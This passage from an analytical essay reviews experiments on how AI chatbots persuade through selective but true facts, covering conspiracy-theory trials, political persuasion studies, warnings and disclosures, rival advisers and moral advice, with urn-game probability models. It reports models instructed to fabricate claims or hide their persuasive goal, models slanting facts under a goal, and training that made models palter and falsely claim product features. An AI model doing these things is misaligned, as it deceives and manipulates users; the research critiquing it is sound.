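Some claims were still inaccurate. Across the three studies, the chatbot made about 40 factual claims per conversation. An average score of 90 could mean that every claim was nearly right. It could also mean that 36 claims were perfectly accurate and four were completely false, since

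(36 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 40 = 90.

If one of those four was an invented document, it may have persuaded people more than the other 39 claims together. Ruling this out would require knowing how people responded when none of the claims was false.

The chatbot was also fluent and patient, and it took seriously an idea that the participant already partly believed. Any sympathetic conversation about a theory might raise belief in it a little, whatever facts came up. These studies had no neutral conversation for comparison, because every participant talked to a chatbot that had been assigned a side. A third group, in which the same model presented accurate facts from both sides, would have shown how much the choice of facts mattered.

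The rule may have changed the chatbot's manner as well as its facts. A model told to be accurate probably hedges more and concedes more to the other side. If so, part of the fall in persuasion came from a less confident tone, and a chatbot that selected true facts just as carefully but stated them boldly would have been more persuasive.

The model sometimes changed sides during a conversation. The classifier used only the first reply, so it may have counted some conversations as attempts to promote a theory even though the model later argued against that theory. Including those conversations would make a truthful case for a conspiracy theory look weaker than it is.

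It is also unclear how much of the effect was a mistake. Unlike receivers in the Farina experiment, these participants had no correct answer to aim for. Someone who learns for the first time that a congressional committee suspected a conspiracy has reason to become a little less sceptical, even if she allows for the speaker's choice of facts. Nobody can say how much less, so the 8 points can't be converted into a response gap. The participants also hadn't been told that the assistant was arguing for one side, and trusting an adviser who seems neutral is more reasonable than ignoring a known motive.

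### More claims, more persuasion

Political conversations give better evidence on how facts persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

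The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, were less persuasive than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

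Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all the models, training methods and instructions they tested, the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than ten otherwise. At 0.30 points each, 15 extra claims would correspond to about 4.5 points.

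The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so this figure could include other effects of telling a model to use evidence, such as a more authoritative style. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Most changes that made models more persuasive also made them use more claims, and this broader pattern is more convincing.

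In the terms of the Farina experiment, a chatbot has an enormous N and a large K, because it can draw on far more facts than any job applicant or advertiser and can present 25 of them in a few minutes. A naive reader's opinion will shift a little further with each fact. But a careful reader who is learning about an unfamiliar policy will also change her opinion as she hears more evidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two responses.

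### Whether falsehoods add anything

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it can invent facts and so always has another claim to make. They told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The model either mostly failed to follow the instruction or was already making nearly as many errors as it would have made on purpose. But a comparison across all the experimental conditions also found that models were no more persuasive where they made more inaccurate claims, after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

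Persuasion and inaccuracy still tended to rise together. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues see some evidence that the errors are a by-product of persuasion and not a cause of it. A model told to supply more facts may be less selective about which ones it uses. If the errors are a by-product, a developer could make a persuasive chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive.

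This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiment, where the truthfulness rule made the chatbot less persuasive even when it did argue for the theory. The difference in topics may explain this. There are plenty of true things to say both for and against a tax rise or a new railway, so a model gains little by making things up, whereas a model arguing that the moon landing was faked soon runs out of true material. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that the rule barely reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness when it argued against a conspiracy theory.

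### Newer models and smaller sets of facts

All three studies used GPT-4o, which was already old when Costello and colleagues published their results. Newer models may be better at finding true facts that support a weak case, or less likely to look for them, but these studies can't show which.

A more recent paper, *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), tested how models present facts when someone gives them a goal. It used 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, and 160 decisions that a person might face, such as whether to buy a financial product. For each decision, a model received three facts in favour and three against. It then wrote one neutral summary and one in the role of an institution with an aim, such as increasing enrolment at a university.

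When they had a goal, the models moved the favourable facts nearer the start and described them in more flattering terms, but they hardly ever left out more of the unfavourable facts. A cost of up to $8,900, for example, might become "just $8,900". DeepSeek v4 shifted its wording the most, when it reasoned at length before answering. The largest change in omissions came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and amounted to about one fact in every eleven summaries. GPT-5.4 showed no change in omissions.

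These results suggest that a model given only a few facts will slant them through order and wording. They are weaker evidence about selection, because six short facts fit easily into a summary and there is little need to drop any. A chatbot discussing the Kennedy assassination, by contrast, has to leave out nearly everything written about it. Giannouris and colleagues also compared only the texts and did not test whether the slanted summaries misled readers.

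Models can learn to palter without being told to persuade. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied two small Llama models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users immediately. The training made paltering more frequent and more harmful, but it also led the models to make plainly false claims. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, the share of one model's replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 12 to 68 per cent. Because the training encouraged both paltering and false claims, the experiment doesn't show whether a model that had learned never to state a falsehood would palter more to compensate. People in the study agreed very little about which replies counted as paltering or as other kinds of empty or evasive talk, although a majority usually sided with the AI system that labelled the replies.

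### How much true evidence each side has

Costello and colleagues chose conspiracy theories as examples of claims that are unlikely to be true, although they note that not all such theories are false. The truthfulness rule therefore limited the chatbot arguing for a theory much more than the one arguing against it. Most of the evidence was against the theory, so the chatbot arguing for it had to rely on coincidences, unanswered questions and real scandals that resembled the alleged one.

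The sceptical side could also draw on other people's work. David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, told New Atlas (*Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*) that a great deal of debunking material exists for the classic theories, and that a model is good at pulling it together.

On a contested question, both sides may have enough true material to fill a nine-minute conversation. The figure of 8 points for a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory under the rule could then be too low, because that chatbot was short of facts. The figure of 11 points for arguing against a theory could be too high. That chatbot had plenty of facts, but it was also arguing for the better-supported view, and some people may have moved because the evidence was strong. An adviser that selects facts on an evenly balanced question would have plenty of material, but the overall weight of the evidence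 would not favour its side.

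## Feedback, warnings and rival advisers as remedies

Fact-checking offers little protection against an adviser that says only true things. People might instead protect themselves by learning from experience which advisers to rely on, reading a warning before the conversation starts, or hearing from a second adviser who wants the opposite conclusion. Researchers have tested experience and warnings with chatbots, and rival advisers with people.

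### Learning from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes experiments on whether people learn to stop listening to a bad AI adviser. The researchers gave psychology students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the answer the student had given.

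In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students got no feedback. In both, the fifth conversation was about a question the student felt unsure of. A third experiment assigned feedback at random and left out the half-right adviser. Its fifth conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students had adopted the adviser's answer by the end of the fifth conversation.

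| Adviser's record so far | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Never right | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how much students relied on the adviser. They seem to have been dimly aware of the record, since they rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the other two. Jin and colleagues had similarly found that receivers came to judge silence accurately only when they saw the hidden numbers.

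With feedback, students relied less on an adviser that had misled them, but still too much. Someone who began with no idea how accurate the adviser was, and then saw it get four answers out of four wrong, would put the chance of a correct fifth answer at about

(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/6.

Yet 61 per cent of the unsure students switched to its answer. The researchers estimate that about 40 per cent of people this unsure would have switched by chance.

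In the third experiment, feedback also made students more likely to follow wrong advice from an adviser with a good record. It raised the share who followed the adviser who had always been right from 38 to 67 per cent, although that adviser was now wrong. It cut the share who followed the adviser who had never been right from 48 to 21 per cent. The students' reasoning may have been sound. By design, they had been wrong about two of the first four questions, despite feeling confident about all of them. Only those who got feedback knew about these mistakes, and they also knew that the always-right adviser had answered all four correctly.

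Students seem to have learned how much to rely on the adviser without getting better at judging its arguments. Some people in the third experiment saw only a line stating the adviser's answer, with no conversation. With feedback, 25 per cent of them followed an adviser with a perfect record and 6 per cent followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. The effect of the adviser's record on how many people it persuaded was not significantly smaller than in conversations. The effect on their confidence was significantly smaller, by a narrow margin.

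Students' existing knowledge gave them some protection. The researchers pooled the first two experiments and looked at opening conversations in which the adviser, which had no track record yet, disagreed with the student. On questions that students felt sure about, the adviser persuaded 84 per cent of them when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Being right did not make it more persuasive on questions they felt unsure about.

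This kind of feedback would be hard to provide for a truthful but selective adviser. These students learned whether the adviser's conclusion was correct. A user who checked only a selective adviser's individual claims would see a perfect record, and a perfect record led most students to give up a correct answer. She would learn more by finding out what the adviser had left out or whether its conclusion was correct. But as the researchers point out, the results of financial or career advice may take a long time to appear and have many causes, and some historical and political questions never get a settled answer.

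### Warning people beforehand

People can be warned even when nobody knows the right answer. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in an experiment with 3,208 Americans. One group read that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, can also be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and "may present information in a biased or selective way". A control group saw no warning. Everyone gave their views on a political topic before and after exchanging at least three messages with a chatbot that was trying to change those views.

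In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome combined four attitude questions with a choice between two charities with different positions on housing. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points out of 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second study, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 6.5 points to a tiny increase. A third group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. Their shift was 3.5 points smaller than the control group's (interval 0.1 to 6.9), but this reduction was not significantly different from that of the general warning.

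Combining the studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48 per cent, with an interval from 37 to 60. When they averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.1 points, which is only a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift in the control groups. The two methods probably differ because they weight studies and topics differently. Warnings had an effect by either method, but the interval makes the 48 per cent figure look a little more precise than it is.

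The warning may also have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures imply. The chatbot always argued against a person's starting view, except when that view was near the middle of the scale. People who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, so part of the shift in every group may have been unrelated to the chatbot. The comparison between groups is still sound because warnings were assigned at random. The work had not been peer reviewed when Orchinik and Rand released it in September 2026.

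*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested what a warning needs to include. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, but not to disclose the system's goal. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with GPT-5.6 Terra. The model had the instructions that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, which included persuading with facts and evidence and not revealing its goal.

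One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with an official "AI generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label, the statement "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, and the main part of its actual instructions. The card stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and the banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change people's opinions.

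| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 |

After adjusting for people's starting views and the policy they discussed, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and nearly 30 per cent of the group without a label remembered seeing one. Disclosing the intent and instructions as well reduced the shift by a further 6.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The shift fell both for policies on which the chatbot was expected to be especially persuasive and for the rest.

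The researchers had told everyone that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People in the first two groups had this strong clue about the chatbot's motive but still moved by about 13 points. Either they didn't connect the campaign with what the chatbot was telling them, or they did and thought it mattered little.

The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose might put people off more than learning the purpose. The researchers used a single model and a single set of instructions, and chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been fairly persuasive. People might also stop noticing a disclosure that they see every day. A real campaign could describe its aims dishonestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A chatbot might also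 favour one side because of its training, in which case there would be no instruction to disclose or audit.

### Discounting everything or working out what is missing

A warned person who changes her opinion half as much as an unwarned one has not necessarily reached a better conclusion. She may have worked out what the chatbot omitted and allowed for it, or she may simply have given less weight to everything it said. Both responses can produce the same average shift in an experiment, but their consequences are very different.

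Farina and colleagues' urn game shows the difference. The receiver starts with a 0.5 probability that the urn is red, and a sender shows her three balls. An A is the best sign of a red urn, and a B is a weaker one. Suppose a warned receiver halves her response to every message, whoever sent it. The last column gives her guesses. The other columns give the correct guess when the sender picked three balls at random, the best three from ten, or the best three from 50.

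| Balls shown | Random three | Best three of ten | Best three of 50 | Halving every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| A, A, B | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

When the sender had ten balls, the warned receiver is too suspicious of three As and far too trusting of two As and a B. A receiver who worked out what the sender had left out would treat the B as bad news and end up with a belief below 0.5, although the evidence looks favourable. Similarly, if a chatbot that can draw on everything written about a policy offers only two anecdotes in its favour, a careful reader might reasonably become more doubtful about the policy.

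General distrust still does some good. After three As from a sender with 50 balls, halving lowers the receiver's estimate from 0.99 to 0.74, which is closer to the correct 0.53. But it lowers her estimate by the same amount when the sender picked the balls honestly and 0.99 was right. Halving therefore reduces her average error after three As only if more than half of the senders who show them selected them from a pool of 50. A warning that makes people discount everything could leave them worse informed if most of the advice they get is fair.

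Neither warning study separates the two responses. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in generative AI. They estimated a drop of 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a drop of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7, and take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But people can trust AI in general as much as before and still discount everything that one chatbot tells them about housing.

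It is also hard to conclude much from the finding that people did no better when they knew which side the chatbot would take, because its side would have become obvious after a reply or two anyway. Knowing which way an adviser leans ought to help someone work out what is missing.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr have the most relevant evidence. People who saw the full disclosure reported more counterarguing (looking for flaws, arguing back in their heads and thinking of contradicting information), by half a point on a seven-point scale. Thinking of contradicting information is close to filling in what the chatbot left out, but looking for flaws in what it said is different. People also answered these questions after giving their final views, so some may have been explaining why they hadn't changed their views. Those who saw the full disclosure also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative,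 as would be expected if the disclosure made them generally distrustful.

A better test would give the same warning to people who then talk to a chatbot that presents a fair sample of the evidence. If the warning halved their response to this chatbot too, it would be making people discount accurate information. Orchinik and Rand say future research should look for ways to reduce manipulation while keeping the benefits of accurate AI, and should test warnings on persuasion for good causes. Researchers could also ask a question with a known answer, as Enke did when he tested his reminder about missing numbers, and check whether the warning moved people's estimates closer to that answer.

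### Hearing from the other side

Unlike a warning, a rival adviser can supply the missing evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They concluded that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows enough about the parties may not need competition, since she can be skeptical of what a single speaker leaves out. For an unsophisticated one, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

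In the example of the job applicant, suppose that a rival wants the employer to guess a low mark and can also show her the certificate. The employer is completely naive and guesses 3 if nobody shows her anything. If the mark is 4 or 5, the applicant shows the certificate. If it is 1 or 2, the rival does. If it is 3, neither gains by showing it, and the naive guess is correct. The employer is therefore right every time, even though she infers nothing from silence.

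More generally, if a naive person is about to reach the wrong conclusion and the parties are truly opposed, at least one of them would prefer the conclusion she would reach with all the facts. That party therefore shows her the facts, which corrects her mistake. This works only if that party knows the facts and can prove them, and if she takes in whatever both sides show her.

Ordinary competition often fails to provide this kind of opposition. When two competing firms' products have the same flaw, neither firm gains by mentioning it. Similarly, two chatbots from competing companies might both leave out a reason not to use a chatbot at all.

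Opposed advisers also help much less when they can show only part of what they know. Suppose two senders see the same 50 balls and each may show three. One wants the receiver to think the urn is red, and the other wants her to think it is yellow. If the urn is red, the first sender shows three As, and the second can still find three Ds almost nine times out of ten. A naive receiver thinks three As favour red by 91 to one and three Ds favour yellow by the same ratio, so the two cancel out and her probability that the urn is red returns to 0.5. If the urn is yellow, she usually sees the same six balls. If she had seen all 50, she could have been almost certain of the colour.

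The second sender keeps her from being confidently wrong, but she still doesn't know the answer. Both senders had the same amount of space, so a question with a clear answer looks evenly balanced. Two chatbots arguing about a policy would create a similar problem if each had far more material than it could fit into a conversation. They could do better by answering each other's points, because each could then explain why the other's best fact was misleading. Even then, Milgrom and Roberts's guarantee would apply only if the reader could follow the exchange until nothing important was missing.

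### Competing senders in the laboratory

Laboratory tests of competition have had mixed results. Sheth (2021), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, adapted the Harvard silence game, in which a sender reports a number from 1 to 5 or stays silent. In one version, each receiver faced a single sender. In the other, she faced two senders with separate numbers, guessed both, and then named the sender she preferred. The computer chose her preferred sender with 75 per cent probability and the other with 25 per cent. Only the chosen sender was paid, so senders had a reason to try to be preferred. The 173 participants in Nottingham played 30 rounds without feedback. These figures come from Sheth's 2019 working paper.

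| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed a 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Senders who disclosed a 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Senders who disclosed a 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Average number behind silence | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Response gap | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Competition made senders more open but did not make receivers significantly more skeptical. When one sender disclosed and the other stayed silent, receivers almost always preferred the one who had disclosed, which gave senders a strong reason to disclose. Yet receivers' guesses about a silent sender were about as high when the other sender disclosed as when both were silent. Sheth had expected the comparison to make receivers more suspicious. Because the hidden numbers fell but the guesses did not, the response gap grew.

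Receivers still earned more, because they faced silence less often and could usually avoid a silent sender. When Sheth left out the benefit of choosing a sender, the gain in earnings was only marginally significant. Competition therefore protected naive receivers mostly by reducing how often they had to interpret silence. This protection would be weaker against selective disclosure, because an adviser can seem open by showing plenty of true evidence.

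*Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) reports a less encouraging result with sellers and bidding buyers. Competition again increased disclosure, but it also made buyers more naive, which cancelled out the benefit. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks because a safety measure makes them feel protected. Buyers apparently assumed that competition would keep sellers honest and so stopped being suspicious.

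Sheth's experiment with competing sellers does not directly test Milgrom and Roberts's argument about opposed parties, because the senders had separate numbers and did not know each other's, so neither could reveal what the other was hiding. In a closer test, two senders would have the same evidence and opposite aims, and researchers would vary how much of the evidence each could show. Researchers would also need to check whether people read each side less carefully when they know someone is arguing the other side, because an adviser could exploit that by presenting a weak opponent as real competition.

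## How far a truthful but selective AI adviser could move moral views

Some philosophers think humanity should spend a long time working out its values before it makes choices it can't reverse, and in some versions of this idea people would consult AI advisers while doing this. Others want moral advisers for everyday use. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) describes proposals for AI systems that would reduce a user's biases, question her as Socrates might, or even make her moral decisions for her. Such an adviser could say only true things and still lead people to one conclusion by selecting which ones to mention.

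Experiments have measured how far one-sided teaching, AI moral advice and AI fundraising move people. None of them isolated the effect of choosing which considerations to present, so part of the answer has to come from a model.

### A week of one-sided reading

The best evidence about everyday behaviour comes from a classroom study that didn't involve AI. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students on four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. For one week, one group studied the ethics of eating meat and the other studied the ethics of giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page essay by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, and could also watch an 11-minute video promoting vegetarianism. Neither group had any reading from the opposing side. A teaching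 assistant then led each class in a 50-minute discussion, raising points for and against.

Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer (a well-known advocate of vegetarianism), expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because earlier research had found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more often than other professors but report eating meat about as often.

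About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The drop seems to have come from many students buying a little less meat, since the receipts showed only one who had clearly become vegetarian.

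A second measure showed no effect. Each student received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in both groups only 10 per cent of those who used it bought a vegetarian meal. Two-thirds of the vouchers went unused, so this test could easily have missed a modest effect. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers had limited control over who joined which class, and vegetarians taught all the meat sessions. But the same team repeated the lesson with 730 students and again reported a fall in meat-eating (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*).

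Rachels's essay is a reasonable stand-in for a selective adviser, but people are unusually easy to persuade on its topic. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because they thought students' opinions about it were unstable. Most philosophers who write about factory farming also agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so the students may have moved towards the conclusion that the full set of arguments supports.

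The charity group shows that one-sided reading can fail to persuade. Those students read an essay in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards they were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the demand, or the essay may have made them realise how much they would have to give up.

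### Moral advice from chatbots

Early studies of chatbots tested whether their moral advice had any influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice and that people followed it even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The 767 participants faced a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save others, according to a summary by bidt, a Bavarian research institute. Eighty per cent of them said the advice had not influenced their answers, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* Many of them may have been right, because they would have given the same answer anyway, but the group as a whole clearly underestimated the effect.

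People don't need to trust an AI adviser for it to affect them. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but they still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules instead of the best overall outcome.

Landes and colleagues used dilemmas that people might take to a chatbot. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each option. In the first experiment, 189 British adults read advice on six such dilemmas. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than those who read generous advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher instead of GPT-4o made no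 significant difference.

In the second experiment, 490 people answered one dilemma, asked a chatbot about other problems, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. Half of them used a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be useless. It advised one person, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. People rated this chatbot as much less trustworthy. But when it later gave the same selfish advice on the dilemma as the sensible chatbot, people moved just as far towards the selfish option, by almost 18 points on the researchers' estimates.

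The advice to sell the laptop online is clearly selective. It mentions the extra $100, what the money could pay for and the uncle's likely understanding, but leaves out the promise. Participants had just read about the promise, so the omission didn't deprive them of any information.

However, the third experiment suggests that most of the effect came from the recommendation itself rather than the selected reasons. Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice with the original reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. A bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The original reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more, and the absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to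 a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong. They cite a second 2026 study, by Krügel's team, in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice also made no difference.

On these figures, one-sided reasons added perhaps 3 points to the effect of the recommendation alone. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes people weigh moral reasons carefully, but it also suggests that selection alone may have little effect on people's views of small dilemmas when they already know the facts. An adviser has more to select from when the subject is unfamiliar.

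In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested conversations instead of short texts. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the actions with a chatbot that argued for leniency if their rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for severity, though only 26 people contributed to the second result. Ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations about other actions.

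This chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations don't rule out drift as the explanation, because they covered actions with both high and low ratings, so any drift would have cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone can know that a speaker is arguing for a position without liking her any less.

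### Donations

A moral view matters more if people act on it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) let 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

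The stakes were low because the money was a bonus that people had just received. It is also unclear how much of the change was a mistake. A person who learns what her pound can buy has a better reason to give it, even if the speaker left out other charities that might do more with the money. The experiment would have shown more about selection if a third group had heard an equally fluent account of the charity's strengths and weaknesses.

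Other experiments in the same work suggest that AI advisers are persuasive partly because they make many claims. When arguing about British policies, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12, and their advantage over trained debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so an adviser that says only true things may be less persuasive. The truthfulness rule in the conspiracy experiment also reduced persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of that work, reports a remaining effect of 4.6 points out of 100.

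### How long the effects last

The table compares early and later effects in the experiments that measured both.

| Experiment | Outcome | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2020) | Share of larger purchases containing meat | Down 5 percentage points in the first two weeks | Down 6 points over the whole period |
| Teng and colleagues | Immorality rating out of 9, after arguments for leniency | Down 0.5 | Down 0.7 after two weeks |
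| Teng and colleagues | Immorality rating out of 9, after arguments for severity | Up 1.3 | Up 1.5 after two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, out of 100 | Up 12.9 | Up 1.9 after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Gift out of £1, AI compared with canvassers | 14.7 pence more | 1.4 pence more after about 4.5 months (not significant) |

Teng and colleagues describe their effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found no sign of fading either, though they had few receipts from later weeks. These results are consistent with the much larger decline that Hackenburg and colleagues measured over months, because an effect can last two weeks and still be mostly gone by the following year.

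The policy results are the better guide to the lasting effect of a single conversation, because the later survey had 2,782 respondents and a control group. About 15 per cent of the original effect remained. However, people who consult an adviser while working out their values would talk to it many times. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or add to them. If each conversation left two lasting points and these accumulated, ten conversations would move a person by 20 points. But later conversations might repeat the same considerations and add almost nothing.

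### An illustration with three considerations

A simple model shows how much selection could do in principle. Suppose someone is undecided about a moral view, so she gives it a probability of 0.50. An adviser tells her three true considerations in its favour. Each is 4.5 times likelier to turn up if the view is right than if it is wrong, and they are independent of one another. If she treats them as a random sample, the odds rise to

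4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 91 to 1,

which is a probability of 0.99.

If the adviser picked the best three of 50, the correct figure is only about 0.53, by the formula behind Farina and colleagues' urn game. An adviser with that many considerations to choose from could nearly always find three this good, even for a view that is wrong. If half of the audience is naive and the rest reason correctly, the average belief is

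0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.76.

Selection has then moved the audience by 26 points without a single false statement, and 23 of those points are an error.

This model is not a forecast, because its figures come from coloured urns and nobody knows how much more likely a real moral consideration is if a view is right than if it is wrong. Considerations also overlap. Three arguments against eating meat may all rest on the claim that animals suffer, in which case they count as little more than one. People who doubt that moral views can be right or wrong can read "right" as "what this person would accept after hearing everything relevant" without changing the arithmetic.

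The share of naive people is also uncertain. In Enke's experiment with missing numbers, the average error was about halfway between the correct answer and complete neglect, which fits the figure of 0.76. Receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment did better. When they saw three balls picked from 50, they were too optimistic by about 11 points, roughly a quarter of the error a fully naive audience would have made. If a quarter of the audience is naive, the average belief in the example falls to 0.64. But those receivers knew how many balls the sender had and what she wanted, and they had practised.

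### Reasons to expect larger effects

People in the Harvard game learned what to infer when a number was withheld because they saw it after each round. People who take moral advice are not shown the right answer afterwards, so their main check on the adviser is their own sense of what is right, which the adviser may already have changed. If an adviser persuades someone that animals matter less than she thought, she will find its next piece of advice about animals more reasonable, and it will seem increasingly reliable to her.

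The pool of moral considerations is also vast, and the listener can't see its size. An adviser can draw on centuries of philosophy and invent a new thought experiment when the existing ones don't help. A careful listener who believes the adviser had ten considerations to choose from, when it actually had 50, will end up at 0.93 instead of 0.53. Warning her that the adviser is selective would not help, because she already knows that.

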